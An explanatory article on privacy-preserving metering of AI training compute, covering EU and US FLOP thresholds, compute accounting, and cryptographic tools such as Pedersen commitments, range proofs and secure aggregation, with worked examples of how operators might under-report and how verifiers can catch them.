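# Privacy-preserving compute metering with zero-knowledge proofs and secure aggregation

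## What is compute metering, and why would anyone want it private?

Compute metering measures how much calculation a set of computer chips performs over a period, much as an electricity meter records how much power a household draws. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractional values. Lawmakers have begun to write rules that apply once the total used to train an AI model passes a fixed threshold. The company that runs the chips (the operator) can work out the total from its own records, but a regulator, treaty partner or auditor checking it (the verifier) mostly has to take the operator's word. Privacy-preserving metering aims to let an operator prove something about its count, such as that it stayed under a limit, without revealing the underlying records.

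### Why the rules count operations

Regulators care about what a model can do, but that is hard to establish from outside, and often even the developers cannot establish it. Computing power therefore serves as a proxy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives mostly physical reasons for using it. Frontier training needs computing power, in amounts that have roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips fill large buildings that are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, governments can withhold the chips, and their output can be counted. A single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

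Training compute is a rough stand-in for capability. A fixed threshold in a statute becomes outdated as training runs grow, and developers can gain capability in ways the count misses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists several, including transferring a large model's abilities to a smaller one and spending more computation on answering questions instead of on training.

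The European Union sets the lower of the two main compute thresholds now in law. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total, according to the European Commission's guidelines, which PPC Land (2025) reproduced. Providers of such models must assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to meet it, and the notice must include their own estimate of the compute and the method behind it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*). These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission can now also evaluate models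 and restrict access to the market, and fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

The US threshold is ten times higher. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois use the same threshold in their own laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Only California's law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is in force today. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the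 legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the first duties under the Illinois act begin the same day. It is uncertain how long the state laws will last, because the US government has stated that it wants a federal law to override them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

### Who knows the count today

Compute figures mostly come from the developer. Ansari reviewed the EU Act, the US order and Britain's voluntary scheme and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking whether a figure was accurate or whether a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

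California's law relies on the developer even more. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the compute used in the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, which closes one of the easier loopholes. But the public report required for each new model covers things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, not compute. The developer calculates the total, decides whether the law covers it, and need not show anyone the calculation. The legislature seems to have noticed this problem, because it requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions by January 1, 2027, with an eye to making them "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

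Unlike the other two, Illinois requires yearly independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits start in 2028 and cover the developer's safety framework and disclosures. That version doesn't require the auditor's report to include a FLOP count.

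There is one other party with good records. Companies that rent out chips already know which chips a customer had and for how long, because they bill for them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, call the resulting estimate "compute accounting". The crude version multiplies four numbers:

compute used ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. A more precise estimate uses hardware measurements instead of an assumed utilisation. Customers would find it very hard or impossible to falsify billing records, so these records provide a real check. The check is weaker for the firms that matter most, because many leading AI companies own their data centres or have close partnerships with the companies that do, which makes the record-keeper hardly independent. A customer can also split its work among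 several providers, so that each sees only a modest total.

### What a usage log gives away

Operators could report their compute use by handing over their chip logs, but detailed logs can reveal engineering knowledge that companies would rather keep from competitors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has internal counters for operations, instructions, traffic to neighbouring chips, memory accesses and power draw. A log that sampled these counters every few seconds on every chip, and listed each chip's server and who was renting it, would record how the work was organised as well as how much of it there was. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to stand out by their steady utilisation and by communication patterns that follow from the way engineers split a model across chips.

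Some evidence suggests that outsiders could infer details of a workload from such traces. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on logs from more than 3,000 jobs reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, and that other researchers got good results from power draw alone. They caution that these results may not carry over to commercial data centres, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups and in tidier conditions. A leak is therefore plausible, but its size on a frontier cluster is unknown.

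A rival who saw a log with just one number per chip per day could tell how many chips a company has and when a big run started, and might guess a release date from the day the chips went idle. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location or computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. Civil liberties are also a concern. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) points out that hardware monitoring meant for the largest developers could be used to surveil people using the same chips for legitimate purposes.

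The strength of the case for cryptography depends on who the verifier is. A national regulator can promise confidentiality, or send someone to read the logs on the operator's premises. The Illinois bill already lets developers insist on on-site review during audits and restrict note-taking. An operator that trusts its regulator may not need cryptography. The case is much stronger when the verifier is a rival state, or when competing companies would have to show their figures to one another.

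### Three operators and a cap

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Every chip in it can perform at most 10^15 FLOP per second, runs at 40% of that on average, and produces one reading a day for 90 days. A reading is one usage figure from one chip for one period, signed with a key held in the chip. A single chip gets through 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5×10^19 FLOP, in a day, and about 3.1×10^21 over the quarter. Three companies run these chips:

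| Operator | Chips | Readings in the quarter | Usage in the quarter (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 900,000 | 3.1×10^25 |
| B | 20,000 | 1,800,000 | 6.2×10^25 |
| C | 5,000 | 450,000 | 1.6×10^25 |
| Together | 35,000 | 3,150,000 | 1.09×10^26 |

Each operator claims to stay under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per quarter. The cap uses the American figure but applies it to everything an operator's chips do in three months, whereas the real laws count the training of one model at a time. It is an open question which of these an operator should prove. The sizes are realistic enough. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. That implies a peak of about 6×10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, so the invented chips are a bit faster.

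Each operator is under the cap, but together the three are about 9% over it. That may be fine if A, B and C are unrelated. If one developer is renting from all three, this is the splitting problem again, and no single operator's records would reveal it.

This assumes that the verifier has a chip register, an agreed list of chips whose readings must all be counted. Without one, B could leave out half its chips. It also assumes that the counters and keys are trustworthy, which is optimistic. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and development, and considers today's counters weak against an operator who wants to cheat.

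### The cryptographic tools

A digital signature ties a message to the holder of a secret key. The signer uses the key to compute a short string from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the string matches the message. If operator A changes one digit of a signed reading, the check fails, and A cannot sign the changed reading without the chip's key.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. Publishing the fingerprint therefore commits the publisher to that file without showing it.

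A Merkle tree does the same job for a long list. The operator hashes every reading, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash (the root) remains. To show that one reading is among A's 900,000, the operator supplies that reading and about 20 hashes, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root.

A plain hash hides a usage figure poorly, because anyone can hash every plausible figure and look for a match. A commitment prevents this by mixing in a secret random number. The operator cannot later claim that the commitment contains a different figure. In some schemes, anyone can add commitments together to get a commitment to the total.

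A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For operator A, the statement might be that the readings under its Merkle root carry valid chip signatures and add up to less than 10^26. Soundness means that nobody can prove a false statement this way, except with negligible probability.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces and gives them to different parties. For example, A's total of 31, in units of 10^24 FLOP, can be split into 412, 877 and 742 if the parties keep only the last three digits of any sum. The pieces add up to 2,031, which leaves 31, but any two of them reveal nothing about A's total. If the parties hold pieces of several numbers, each can add its own pieces to get a piece of the combined total.

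Differential privacy applies to published figures. The publisher adds enough random noise that including or removing any one contributor changes the probability of any given result by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. When ε is small, nobody can infer a single contribution with confidence.

Metering proposals combine these tools in three main ways. An operator can commit to its chips' signed readings and give a zero-knowledge proof that its total is under the cap. In the example, A, B and C could all do this truthfully, and the verifier would still not learn that the three of them together are over. Secure aggregation addresses that case with a protocol, often built on secret sharing, that lets several parties learn the sum of their private numbers and nothing more. Operators can also publish figures that are rounded to a range or have noise added. This is the least demanding of the three, but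 the verifier still has to trust the number the operator started from, and the rounding or noise can hide a breach. The joint total here is over the cap by about 9×10^24 FLOP, so noise of that size could easily make it look compliant.

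## What should the proof say?

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only the statement it proves, so the parties have to choose a statement that is useful to the verifier. An operator could make a claim about one chip, one site, everything it runs, or everything that went into one trained model.

| The claim covers | It rules out | It misses | It reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip | That chip exceeding its own limit | Whatever the other chips did | Whether that chip was under its limit |
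| One site | A run over the cap inside one building | Runs spread over several buildings | Which sites were under the limit |
| One operator | A run over the cap on that operator's chips within the period | Runs that span several periods or operators | Whether the total was under the cap |
| One trained model | That model having used more than the limit | Every other model, and work hidden in the model's inputs | That the model exists and used less than the limit |

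Claims about single chips are nearly uninformative for this purpose. If A divides the cap of 10^26 FLOP evenly among its 10,000 chips, each chip may use 10^22 FLOP, which is more than it could perform in 90 days at full speed.

Site totals are more useful, partly because an inspector can visit a building and measure its power. But an operator can spread one run over several buildings. Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects future data centres to be large enough that operators won't need to do this, though he was guessing in reply to a reader of his working paper on the forum LessWrong.

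A claim about everything an operator runs closes that gap. If A proves that all its chips together did less than 10^26 FLOP in the quarter, then no model trained on A's chips in that quarter alone can have passed 10^26, and the verifier needn't know what any of the jobs were. But B, which uses 6.2×10^25 FLOP a quarter, could spend two quarters on one model, reach 1.24×10^26, and truthfully prove both times that it had stayed under the cap. A developer could also split the work across several operators. The claim is also too broad, because it counts a chip that answers customers' questions the same as a chip that trains a model. An operator with a popular chatbot might exceed the cap without training anything.

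The laws count compute per model, so a claim about one model fits them best. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data going in and out. Each time the chip produces an intermediate result, this processor attaches a signed receipt for the FLOP used. Later processors add up the receipts, back to the random numbers from which training started. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result K, the final receipt can give the sum, or just confirm that K took less than L FLOP. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, estimates that the log for a million separate sources would take only about 30 MB. The enclosures are still a proposal, but a cryptographic proof of the training computation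 could in principle establish the same upper limit.

The weak point is outside data. An operator could do part of the work on other chips and bring in the result labelled as training data. The companion report suggests logging the hash and amount of all outside data, but this wouldn't show how much computation had produced it. An operator could also export the finished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), then train them further or merge them with another model's. Petrie and colleagues think such tricks are somewhat unlikely to help more than a tenfold increase in compute would, and they advise setting conservative limits. The European and American thresholds are themselves only a factor of ten apart, so I don't find this estimate very reassuring.

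### Every chip, every day

Suppose B ran at 80% of peak speed for the quarter instead of 40%. Its chips did 1.24×10^26 FLOP, well over the cap of 10^26. B now drops a fifth of its 1,800,000 readings and proves that the rest add up to less than the cap. Their sum is 9.95×10^25, so the claim is true. Every signature is valid, the arithmetic is right, and a sound proof system accepts the proof. B could even have committed to an empty log and truthfully proved that it added up to zero. A proof that the committed readings sum to less than the cap therefore doesn't show that B complied, unless there is also a guarantee that B committed all of its readings.

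In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Signatures help only with correctness. To cover completeness, B has to prove that the committed log holds exactly one validly signed reading for every chip on the register and every day of the quarter, and that all these readings add up to less than 10^26 FLOP.

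Each part of that sentence blocks a way of cheating. A count of the readings wouldn't reveal that B had left out a busy chip's reading and entered an idle chip's twice. Each reading also has to start where the chip's previous one ended, because daily readings that covered only 23 hours would leave about 4% of the quarter unrecorded.

Some readings will go missing by accident, since chips fail and networks drop out. A simple rule is to count each missing reading as a full day at top speed, 8.6×10^19 FLOP, so that an operator never gains by losing one. Operators well under the cap can still lose many readings. At its normal 40%, for example, B could lose two readings in five and still prove its total was under the cap.

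None of this helps if the register is missing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations would take 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak speed, which is little more than 1% of those 4.5 million chips.

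Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips is feasible, because so few firms make them, but that finding hidden existing chips is much harder. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones, so C's 5,000 chips could well escape notice. A LessWrong reader told Cankaya that his scheme first needed trusted chip tracking. Cankaya agreed, called tracking more a political problem than a technical one, and left it out of scope.

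Gaps too small to matter alone can also add up, for example if an operator combines a few unregistered chips with a little unreported use of registered ones. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the limit for each kind of gap at half of what would count as a violation.

### When the chip count is enough

A chip can't do more computation than its peak speed times the length of the period. For A's 10,000 chips over 90 days, that ceiling is 10^4 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 7.8×10^6 s = 7.8×10^25 FLOP. This is below the cap, so A can't have broken it and doesn't need a meter or a proof. The same goes for C, whose ceiling is 3.9×10^25, and for anyone with fewer than about 12,860 of these chips. B's ceiling is 1.56×10^26, which is above the cap, so B does need to prove that it stayed under.

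Baker and colleagues make the same point about a rule that caps how much computing power an actor may own. The verifier needs ownership declarations and a search for undeclared clusters, but no information about usage. They regard ownership data as less sensitive than usage data, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. A company that hides its chip count from a competitor may disagree, but a verifier with a register already has that number.

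The ceiling makes the proof easier even for B. B breaks the cap only if it averages more than 64% of peak speed over the quarter, and it ran at 40%. A fairly crude meter could distinguish 40% from 64%. Alternatively, B could show that about 7,200 of its chips stayed off for the whole quarter.

The ceiling depends on the chip's peak speed, which is higher for shorter, less precise number formats. In a cost estimate, Baker and colleagues put an H100 at 1.98×10^15 operations per second, more than three times the peak of about 6×10^14 implied by Heim and colleagues' estimate of a large run. A's exemption would fail if its chips were 29% faster than their stated peak. The rule therefore has to specify which operations count, and someone has to check the manufacturer's figure. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip with known reference chips, or taking one of the chips being checked apart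 and scanning its layers.

### Leaving no room for a hidden run

Sometimes the verifier wants proof that something didn't happen, for example that the operator trained no model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Receipts for the operator's declared models can't establish this, because the operator could leave a forbidden model undeclared. Compute accounting gets around this by relying on the fixed capacity of chips. The operator declares all its workloads, proves that each one is allowed, and shows that together they account for all of that capacity. Heim and colleagues used "compute accounting" to mean an estimate of a customer's usage. Baker and colleagues, and later Petrie and colleagues, use it for this comparison between declared use and total use.

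Suppose B's meters show 6.2×10^25 FLOP for the quarter. B declares 4×10^25 for serving customers and 2×10^25 for five small training runs, none above 10^25. That leaves 2×10^24 unexplained, a fifth of what a forbidden run would need, so B can't have done one that quarter. The unexplained total also has to stay small over time, because B could spread a forbidden run over five such quarters. Without meters, the verifier would have to compare the declarations with B's full capacity of 1.56×10^26, leaving a gap big enough for nine forbidden runs. B therefore has to account for idle time too. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the processor in the enclosure could confirm that a chip was idle or offline.

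Today's chips have no such processor, so Baker and colleagues look at doing the accounting with sensors outside the chip. They describe three ways. One counts the hours for which chips were active and asks how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best achievable utilisation)

The verifier has to assume a high utilisation here, or a cheat could run its chips more efficiently than assumed and use the extra computation for undeclared work. But a high assumption hurts honest operators whose chips run less efficiently. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about 50% of peak. B's chips were on for 43.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier assumes 50% and B achieved 40%, B's complete declaration accounts for only 34.6 million of them. The other 8.6 million would have been enough for a run of 1.6×10^25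 FLOP, which is over the European threshold, and B couldn't prove that it hadn't done one. Baker and colleagues propose assuming a realistic optimum instead of a theoretical one, and helping slower operators reach it, which would mean sharing engineering know-how with them.

A second way estimates the operations from the chips' power draw. But chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that an operator might therefore honestly declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips did 1.5×10^25. Baker and colleagues would limit how many hardware operations an operator may claim for each operation the model needs.

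The third way checks whether each chip's power draw or data traffic looks like the declared work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this with a coil that senses the current feeding a GPU. After recording the chip's declared work as a reference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among declared inference (running a trained model to get answers), typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held across B's 20,000 chips, there would be more than 50,000 false alarms a day. The method also depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for nearly all of the idle time that followed, which is easy to notice. When the operator trained a model during the recording, the monitor could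 miss later hidden training without raising any alarm.

### How yes/no answers leak

A yes-or-no answer seems to be the least an operator could reveal, and Baker and colleagues suggest it as the minimum output for compliance tests. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a precedent from nuclear arms control, a system called CIVET that used simple, inspectable hardware to analyse radiation readings from warheads and gave inspectors only a go/no-go result.

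B loses privacy if the verifier can ask again with different caps. The verifier knows from the register that B's total is between zero and 1.56×10^26 FLOP. It asks B to prove that the total is below half of that, then keeps halving the remaining range. Soundness prevents B from proving a false statement, so the verifier can also narrow the range when B fails to give a proof.

| Proof | Cap the verifier picks (10^25 FLOP) | Can B prove it? | Range left for B's total (10^25 FLOP) |
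|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.78 | Yes | 0 to 7.78 |
| 2 | 3.89 | No | 3.89 to 7.78 |
| 3 | 5.83 | No | 5.83 to 7.78 |
| 4 | 6.80 | Yes | 5.83 to 6.80 |
| 5 | 6.32 | Yes | 5.83 to 6.32 |
| 6 | 6.08 | No | 6.08 to 6.32 |
| 7 | 6.20 | No | 6.20 to 6.32 |

After seven proofs, the verifier has narrowed B's total to a range less than 1% as wide as the original. It can now also work out that B ran its chips at about 40% of peak, which is the kind of information B wanted to keep private.

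A secure protocol can still leak a secret through its answers. In *McFIL*, Zinkus, Cao and Green (2023) call this leakage inherent to the functionality. Their software takes a description of a function and works out which inputs would reveal the most about the other party's secret. Given a protocol in which two people compare their wealth without revealing it, the software rediscovered on its own the strategy of halving the range of possible values with each run. This recovers a 32-bit secret in about 32 runs, even if every run is provably secure.

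To prevent this, the rule should fix the cap in advance instead of letting the verifier choose it, and each operator should prove compliance once per period. Several fixed caps would reveal a little more, especially if different verifiers share results, but not much if the caps are widely spaced. If A, B and C each had to answer for both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the verifier would learn only that each total lies between those caps, which are a factor of ten apart.

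Limiting the number of questions also works if the limit suits the size of the secret. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an AI auditor that inspects private files inside an enclave (a protected region of a processor) and gives one of four fixed answers to each question. A session of about 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits, far less than a codebase contains. A usage total is a much smaller secret, and 40 yes/no answers would be enough to determine B's total to within 1.4×10^14 FLOP, about a seventh of a second's work for one chip. Failures also need a limit. Cankaya notes that a verifier's device could leak one bit each time it failed on purpose.

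### Is a FLOP total worth proving?

Cankaya's more basic objection is that a model's total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, gives little information about whether anyone is keeping the rules of an AI agreement. He imagines an agreement between the United States, China and others with rules such as keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable by people, committing to every model during and after training, deploying only approved models, and never using them for banned purposes like covert influence campaigns. He thinks the hardest violation to catch is an operator running an approved model for a banned purpose, and the FLOP count could then be the same as for a permitted one. He therefore wants evidence fine enough to identify every pass through a model. Monitors would send the verifier hashes of the data centre's network traffic, and the verifier could later have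 random samples replayed in a sealed environment.

I think he is right about those rules. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that "trained with fewer than X FLOP" may not capture a goal like preventing harmful capabilities. But the thresholds in the European and American laws are FLOP counts, so a verifier checking them needs to know the total.

Coarse claims are also closer to being checkable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that verifiers could check now or soon. Cankaya's replay is least ready for training, which is the activity the laws regulate. One LessWrong reader objected that exact replay would mean freezing an operator's entire software stack. The reader accepted Cankaya's reply that inference is usually repeatable already, but maintained the objection for training. Cankaya suggests starting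 with inference and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. A hard FLOP limit also leaves less room for dispute than a judgment about what a workload was for. Cankaya would use AI agents to make that judgment, and another reader worried that they would raise so many false alarms that a cheat could explain away a real one.

A third reader argued for checks that are "near-term, broad and coarse", using data that cloud providers already collect. A verdict of "potentially training" would trigger an inspection without having to prove anything. A cap on total FLOP could work the same way. An operator that can't prove it is under the cap may have an ordinary explanation, such as a batch of lost readings, so Baker and colleagues propose starting with a request for clarification. Only if that failed would a focused investigation follow and, in extreme cases, a demand to switch off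 the chips.

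## How can an operator prove its total is under a cap without showing the readings?

Cryptographers have two main ways to build such a proof. In the first, each chip seals its reading in a commitment and signs the commitment, so the verifier can add up the sealed readings itself. In the second, each chip signs its plain reading, the operator keeps the readings private, and a single general-purpose proof shows that the signatures are valid, the sum is correct and the total is under the cap. For example, three chips might have readings of 3, 5 and 4, with a cap of 15.

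### Adding up sealed readings

The sealing method is the Pedersen commitment. Everyone agrees on a mathematical group, which here means a set of numbers that people can multiply together without ever leaving the set, and on two members of it, g and h. To seal a reading x, the chip picks a random number r and computes

C = g^x × h^r

Powers of g eventually return to 1 and repeat, and the number of steps this takes is the order of the group. Real systems use groups with an order of around 10^77. An example small enough to work by hand uses multiplication modulo 107 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 107), with g = 4, h = 9 and an order of 53.

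| Chip | Reading x | Random r | Commitment, 4^x × 9^r mod 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 27 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |

Each chip signs its commitment and gives x and r to the operator, who forwards only the signed commitment. The verifier checks the signatures and multiplies the commitments: 27 × 19 × 12 = 57 mod 107. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so 57 is also 4^(3+5+4) × 9^(6+2+5), or 4^12 × 9^13. The verifier now holds a commitment to the total without knowing that the total is 12. Designers of private electricity billing used signed commitments this way before anyone proposed them for AI chips.

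The number 57 doesn't reveal the total, because every possible total fits it with some choice of r. For example, 4^4 × 9^1 is also 57, so the total could be 4. Even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the verifier tell which total is the real one. But an operator who could find that second way of writing 57 could also claim a total of 4. This is easy in the toy group, because 9 = 4^17, and anyone who knows the 17 can convert between the two bases. In a real group, finding that exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can solve at this size. The parties must therefore pick g and h so that nobody knows the exponent connecting them. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) suggests deriving such values from a hash function. A large enough quantum computer could find the exponent, which would let an operator fake totals but wouldn't let anyone recover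 old readings.

The chip must also use a new random number r for each reading. If it used the same r on two days, the verifier could divide one commitment by the other to get g raised to the difference between the readings, then try plausible differences until one matched.

The verifier divides a commitment to the cap, 15, by the commitment to the total: 4^15 ÷ 57 = 25 mod 107. The result, 25, is a commitment to the room left under the cap, 15 − 12 = 3. The operator then only has to prove that the committed number isn't negative.

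### Proving that the remainder isn't negative

Exponents in this group wrap around after 52, like hours on a clock, so −1 and 52 are the same number. Because "not negative" therefore has no meaning, the operator has to prove that the remainder lies between 0 and an upper limit well below 53, here 15. This is called a range proof.

The trick is that a number lies between 0 and 15 exactly when four binary digits can spell it. The remainder 3 is 1×1 + 1×2 + 0×4 + 0×8, so its bits, smallest first, are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The operator commits to each bit separately. With random numbers 4, 8, 3 and 1, the four commitments are 29, 23, 87 and 9. The verifier then checks that they recombine into the remainder:

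29 × 23² × 87⁴ × 9⁸ = 25 mod 107

The operator also has to prove that each sealed bit is 0 or 1. Otherwise, as the firm zkSecurity points out in its explanation of range proofs, a cheat could seal arbitrary values and still make the equation balance. Suppose the readings add up to 16, so the remainder is −1. The values 1, −1, 0 and 0 give 1 − 2 = −1, so the recombination check passes. The simplest fix relies on the form of the commitments: a commitment to 0 is a power of h alone, while a commitment to 1 is g times a power of h. For each bit, the operator proves that it knows the exponent of h for one of these two cases, without revealing which.

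Done this way, a 64-bit range proof takes about 8 KB. Bünz and colleagues' method, Bulletproofs, shrinks it by rolling all the conditions into one equation. Write the bits as a list a = (1, 1, 0, 0), and subtract 1 from each to get b = (0, 0, −1, −1). If every a is 0 or 1, then a × b is zero in every position. The operator commits to both lists, and only then does the verifier pick two random numbers, y and z. The operator has to show that

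Σ (a_i − z) × (y^i × (b_i + z) + z² × 2^i) = z² × remainder + δ

where i runs from 0 to 3, and δ = (z − z²) × Σ y^i − z³ × Σ 2^i, which the verifier can compute alone. With y = 3 and z = 2, δ is −200 and both sides come to −188. For the cheat with bits 1, −1, 0 and 0, the left side comes to −198 and the right side to −204. The cheat could fiddle with b to make the two sides agree for one particular y and z, but it would have to guess them before committing. In a group of order 10^77 that is hopeless.

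The lists reveal the remainder, so the operator masks them with random numbers, and the check carries over to the masked lists. To avoid sending the masked lists in full, it uses a random number from the verifier to fold the second half of each list into the first, sends two group elements that let the verifier account for the fold, and repeats until each list has a single entry. Six folds reduce 64 entries to one. The resulting 64-bit range proof is under 700 bytes, and Bünz and colleagues made one in 29 milliseconds on a laptop processor. In practice, the operator replaces the verifier's random choices with hashes of everything it has committed to so far, so it can send the proof as one file with no back-and-forth.

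### Why the sum must not wrap around

Realistic totals are far too small to wrap around the circle. If the chips count in billions of FLOP, the cap of 10^26 FLOP becomes 10^17 units. Operator B's total for the quarter is 6.2×10^16 units, and the remaining 3.8×10^16 fits easily into 64 bits. B's 20,000 chips can do at most 1.56×10^17 units in a quarter, so the sum of honest readings is far below the 10^77 at which it would wrap.

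A fake reading could hide a total that is over the cap. In the toy group, if the third chip did 10 instead of 4, the true total would be 18. If the operator then added a fourth "reading" of 50, the sum would be 68, which wraps around to 15 and leaves a remainder of 0. The operator could produce a valid range proof because the reading of 50 acts as −3.

The same problem came up in cryptocurrencies that hide payment amounts. Elements Project's *Confidential Transactions* explains that large sealed values overflow and behave like negative amounts, so a spender could create coins from nothing. These currencies therefore require a range proof for every payment output, because the spender writes the amounts. In metering, the chip writes the reading, and the operator can't add a reading of 50 without a chip's signature on it. So one range proof for the total is enough, provided the chips sign only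 what they counted.

A verifier who doubts that proviso can also ask for a range proof on every reading. Bulletproofs keeps the combined proof short, because each doubling of the number of readings adds just two group elements. A proof for all 1,800,000 of B's readings would be about 2 KB, but making it would take a single processor thread around 12 hours at the speeds Bünz and colleagues report.

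### Keeping out omissions and replays

In the case where chip 3 did 10 and the true total is 18, the operator can't alter chip 3's signed commitment to 10, so the operator's best hope is to leave that commitment out of the sum.

If the operator drops chip 3's reading, the verifier sees only two commitments for the three chips on the register. Under the rule from the previous section, it counts the missing chip as running at full speed. If a chip can do at most 12 in a period, the verifier multiplies the combined commitment by 4^12, and the total becomes 3 + 5 + 12 = 20. The operator can't prove that this is under 15. The verifier can do all this without opening any commitment.

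The operator could also try to submit chip 3's reading from the previous period, which was 4. This fails because the chip's signature covers the period number as well as the commitment.

The operator could also start the reading late. Say chip 3's internal count was 100 when the last period closed and is 110 now. If the operator can choose when a reading opens, it can wait until the count is 106 and get a signed reading of 4 instead of 10. To prevent this, the chip can commit to its running total since manufacture. The verifier already has last period's commitment to 100, so it divides the new commitment, to 110, by the old one to get a commitment to 10, which covers the whole period.

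Running totals make most of the daily readings unnecessary. The difference between a chip's first and last counts covers everything in between, so B would need only two signed counts per chip for the quarter, or 40,000 instead of 1,800,000 daily readings. Losing a count in the middle of the quarter would not affect the total. Daily counts are still useful in case a chip fails. If a chip dies on day 60, the verifier assumes it ran at full speed only for the days after its last count.

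All of this assumes a count that never decreases. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses such monotonic counters, which have to resist tampering and keep their value across reboots. It suggests using one to store the total number of operations a chip has ever performed. This is awkward to engineer because the total rises so fast, and the simpler kind of counter, which needs no capacitor, can't count it exactly.

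*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a log for autonomous software in which each batch of records carries sequence numbers and the hash of the previous batch. A checker then reports the log as complete, truncated, tampered with or containing a gap. The sequence numbers restart at every boot. A chip meter that did the same would also have to count its boots, or the operator could leave out everything between two of them. Deleting the newest batches is harder to detect because the remaining batches still form a valid chain, so the system regularly sends the latest hash to an independent witness. Such a deletion is easier to detect in a metering scheme, because the verifier knows from the calendar that there must be a final count.

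The chip also needs a reliable date, but the operator controls the building, the network and possibly the clock. One solution is for the verifier to publish a fresh random number when the quarter ends and have every chip sign it together with its count, so that nobody could have made the signature earlier. The operator could still delay the signing, which would shift some work from the new quarter into the old one if the old one had room under its cap, so the verifier also needs to set a deadline.

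An operator might hold back unfavorable signed statements. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips securely store the number of certificates they have issued, which would reveal whether the operator had withheld any. They also mention a harsher option, in which chips lose some of their functions unless they receive confirmation that their certificates arrived.

### Signing plain readings and proving the rest

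In the second design the chip does less. It signs its plain running count with the period number and gives both to the operator. The verifier receives no individual readings, sealed or otherwise. It receives one proof that the operator has data on which this check succeeds:

```
total = 0
for each chip key K in the register:
    check that K signed the opening count for this quarter
    check that K signed the closing count for this quarter
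    total = total + closing count − opening count
check that total < cap
```

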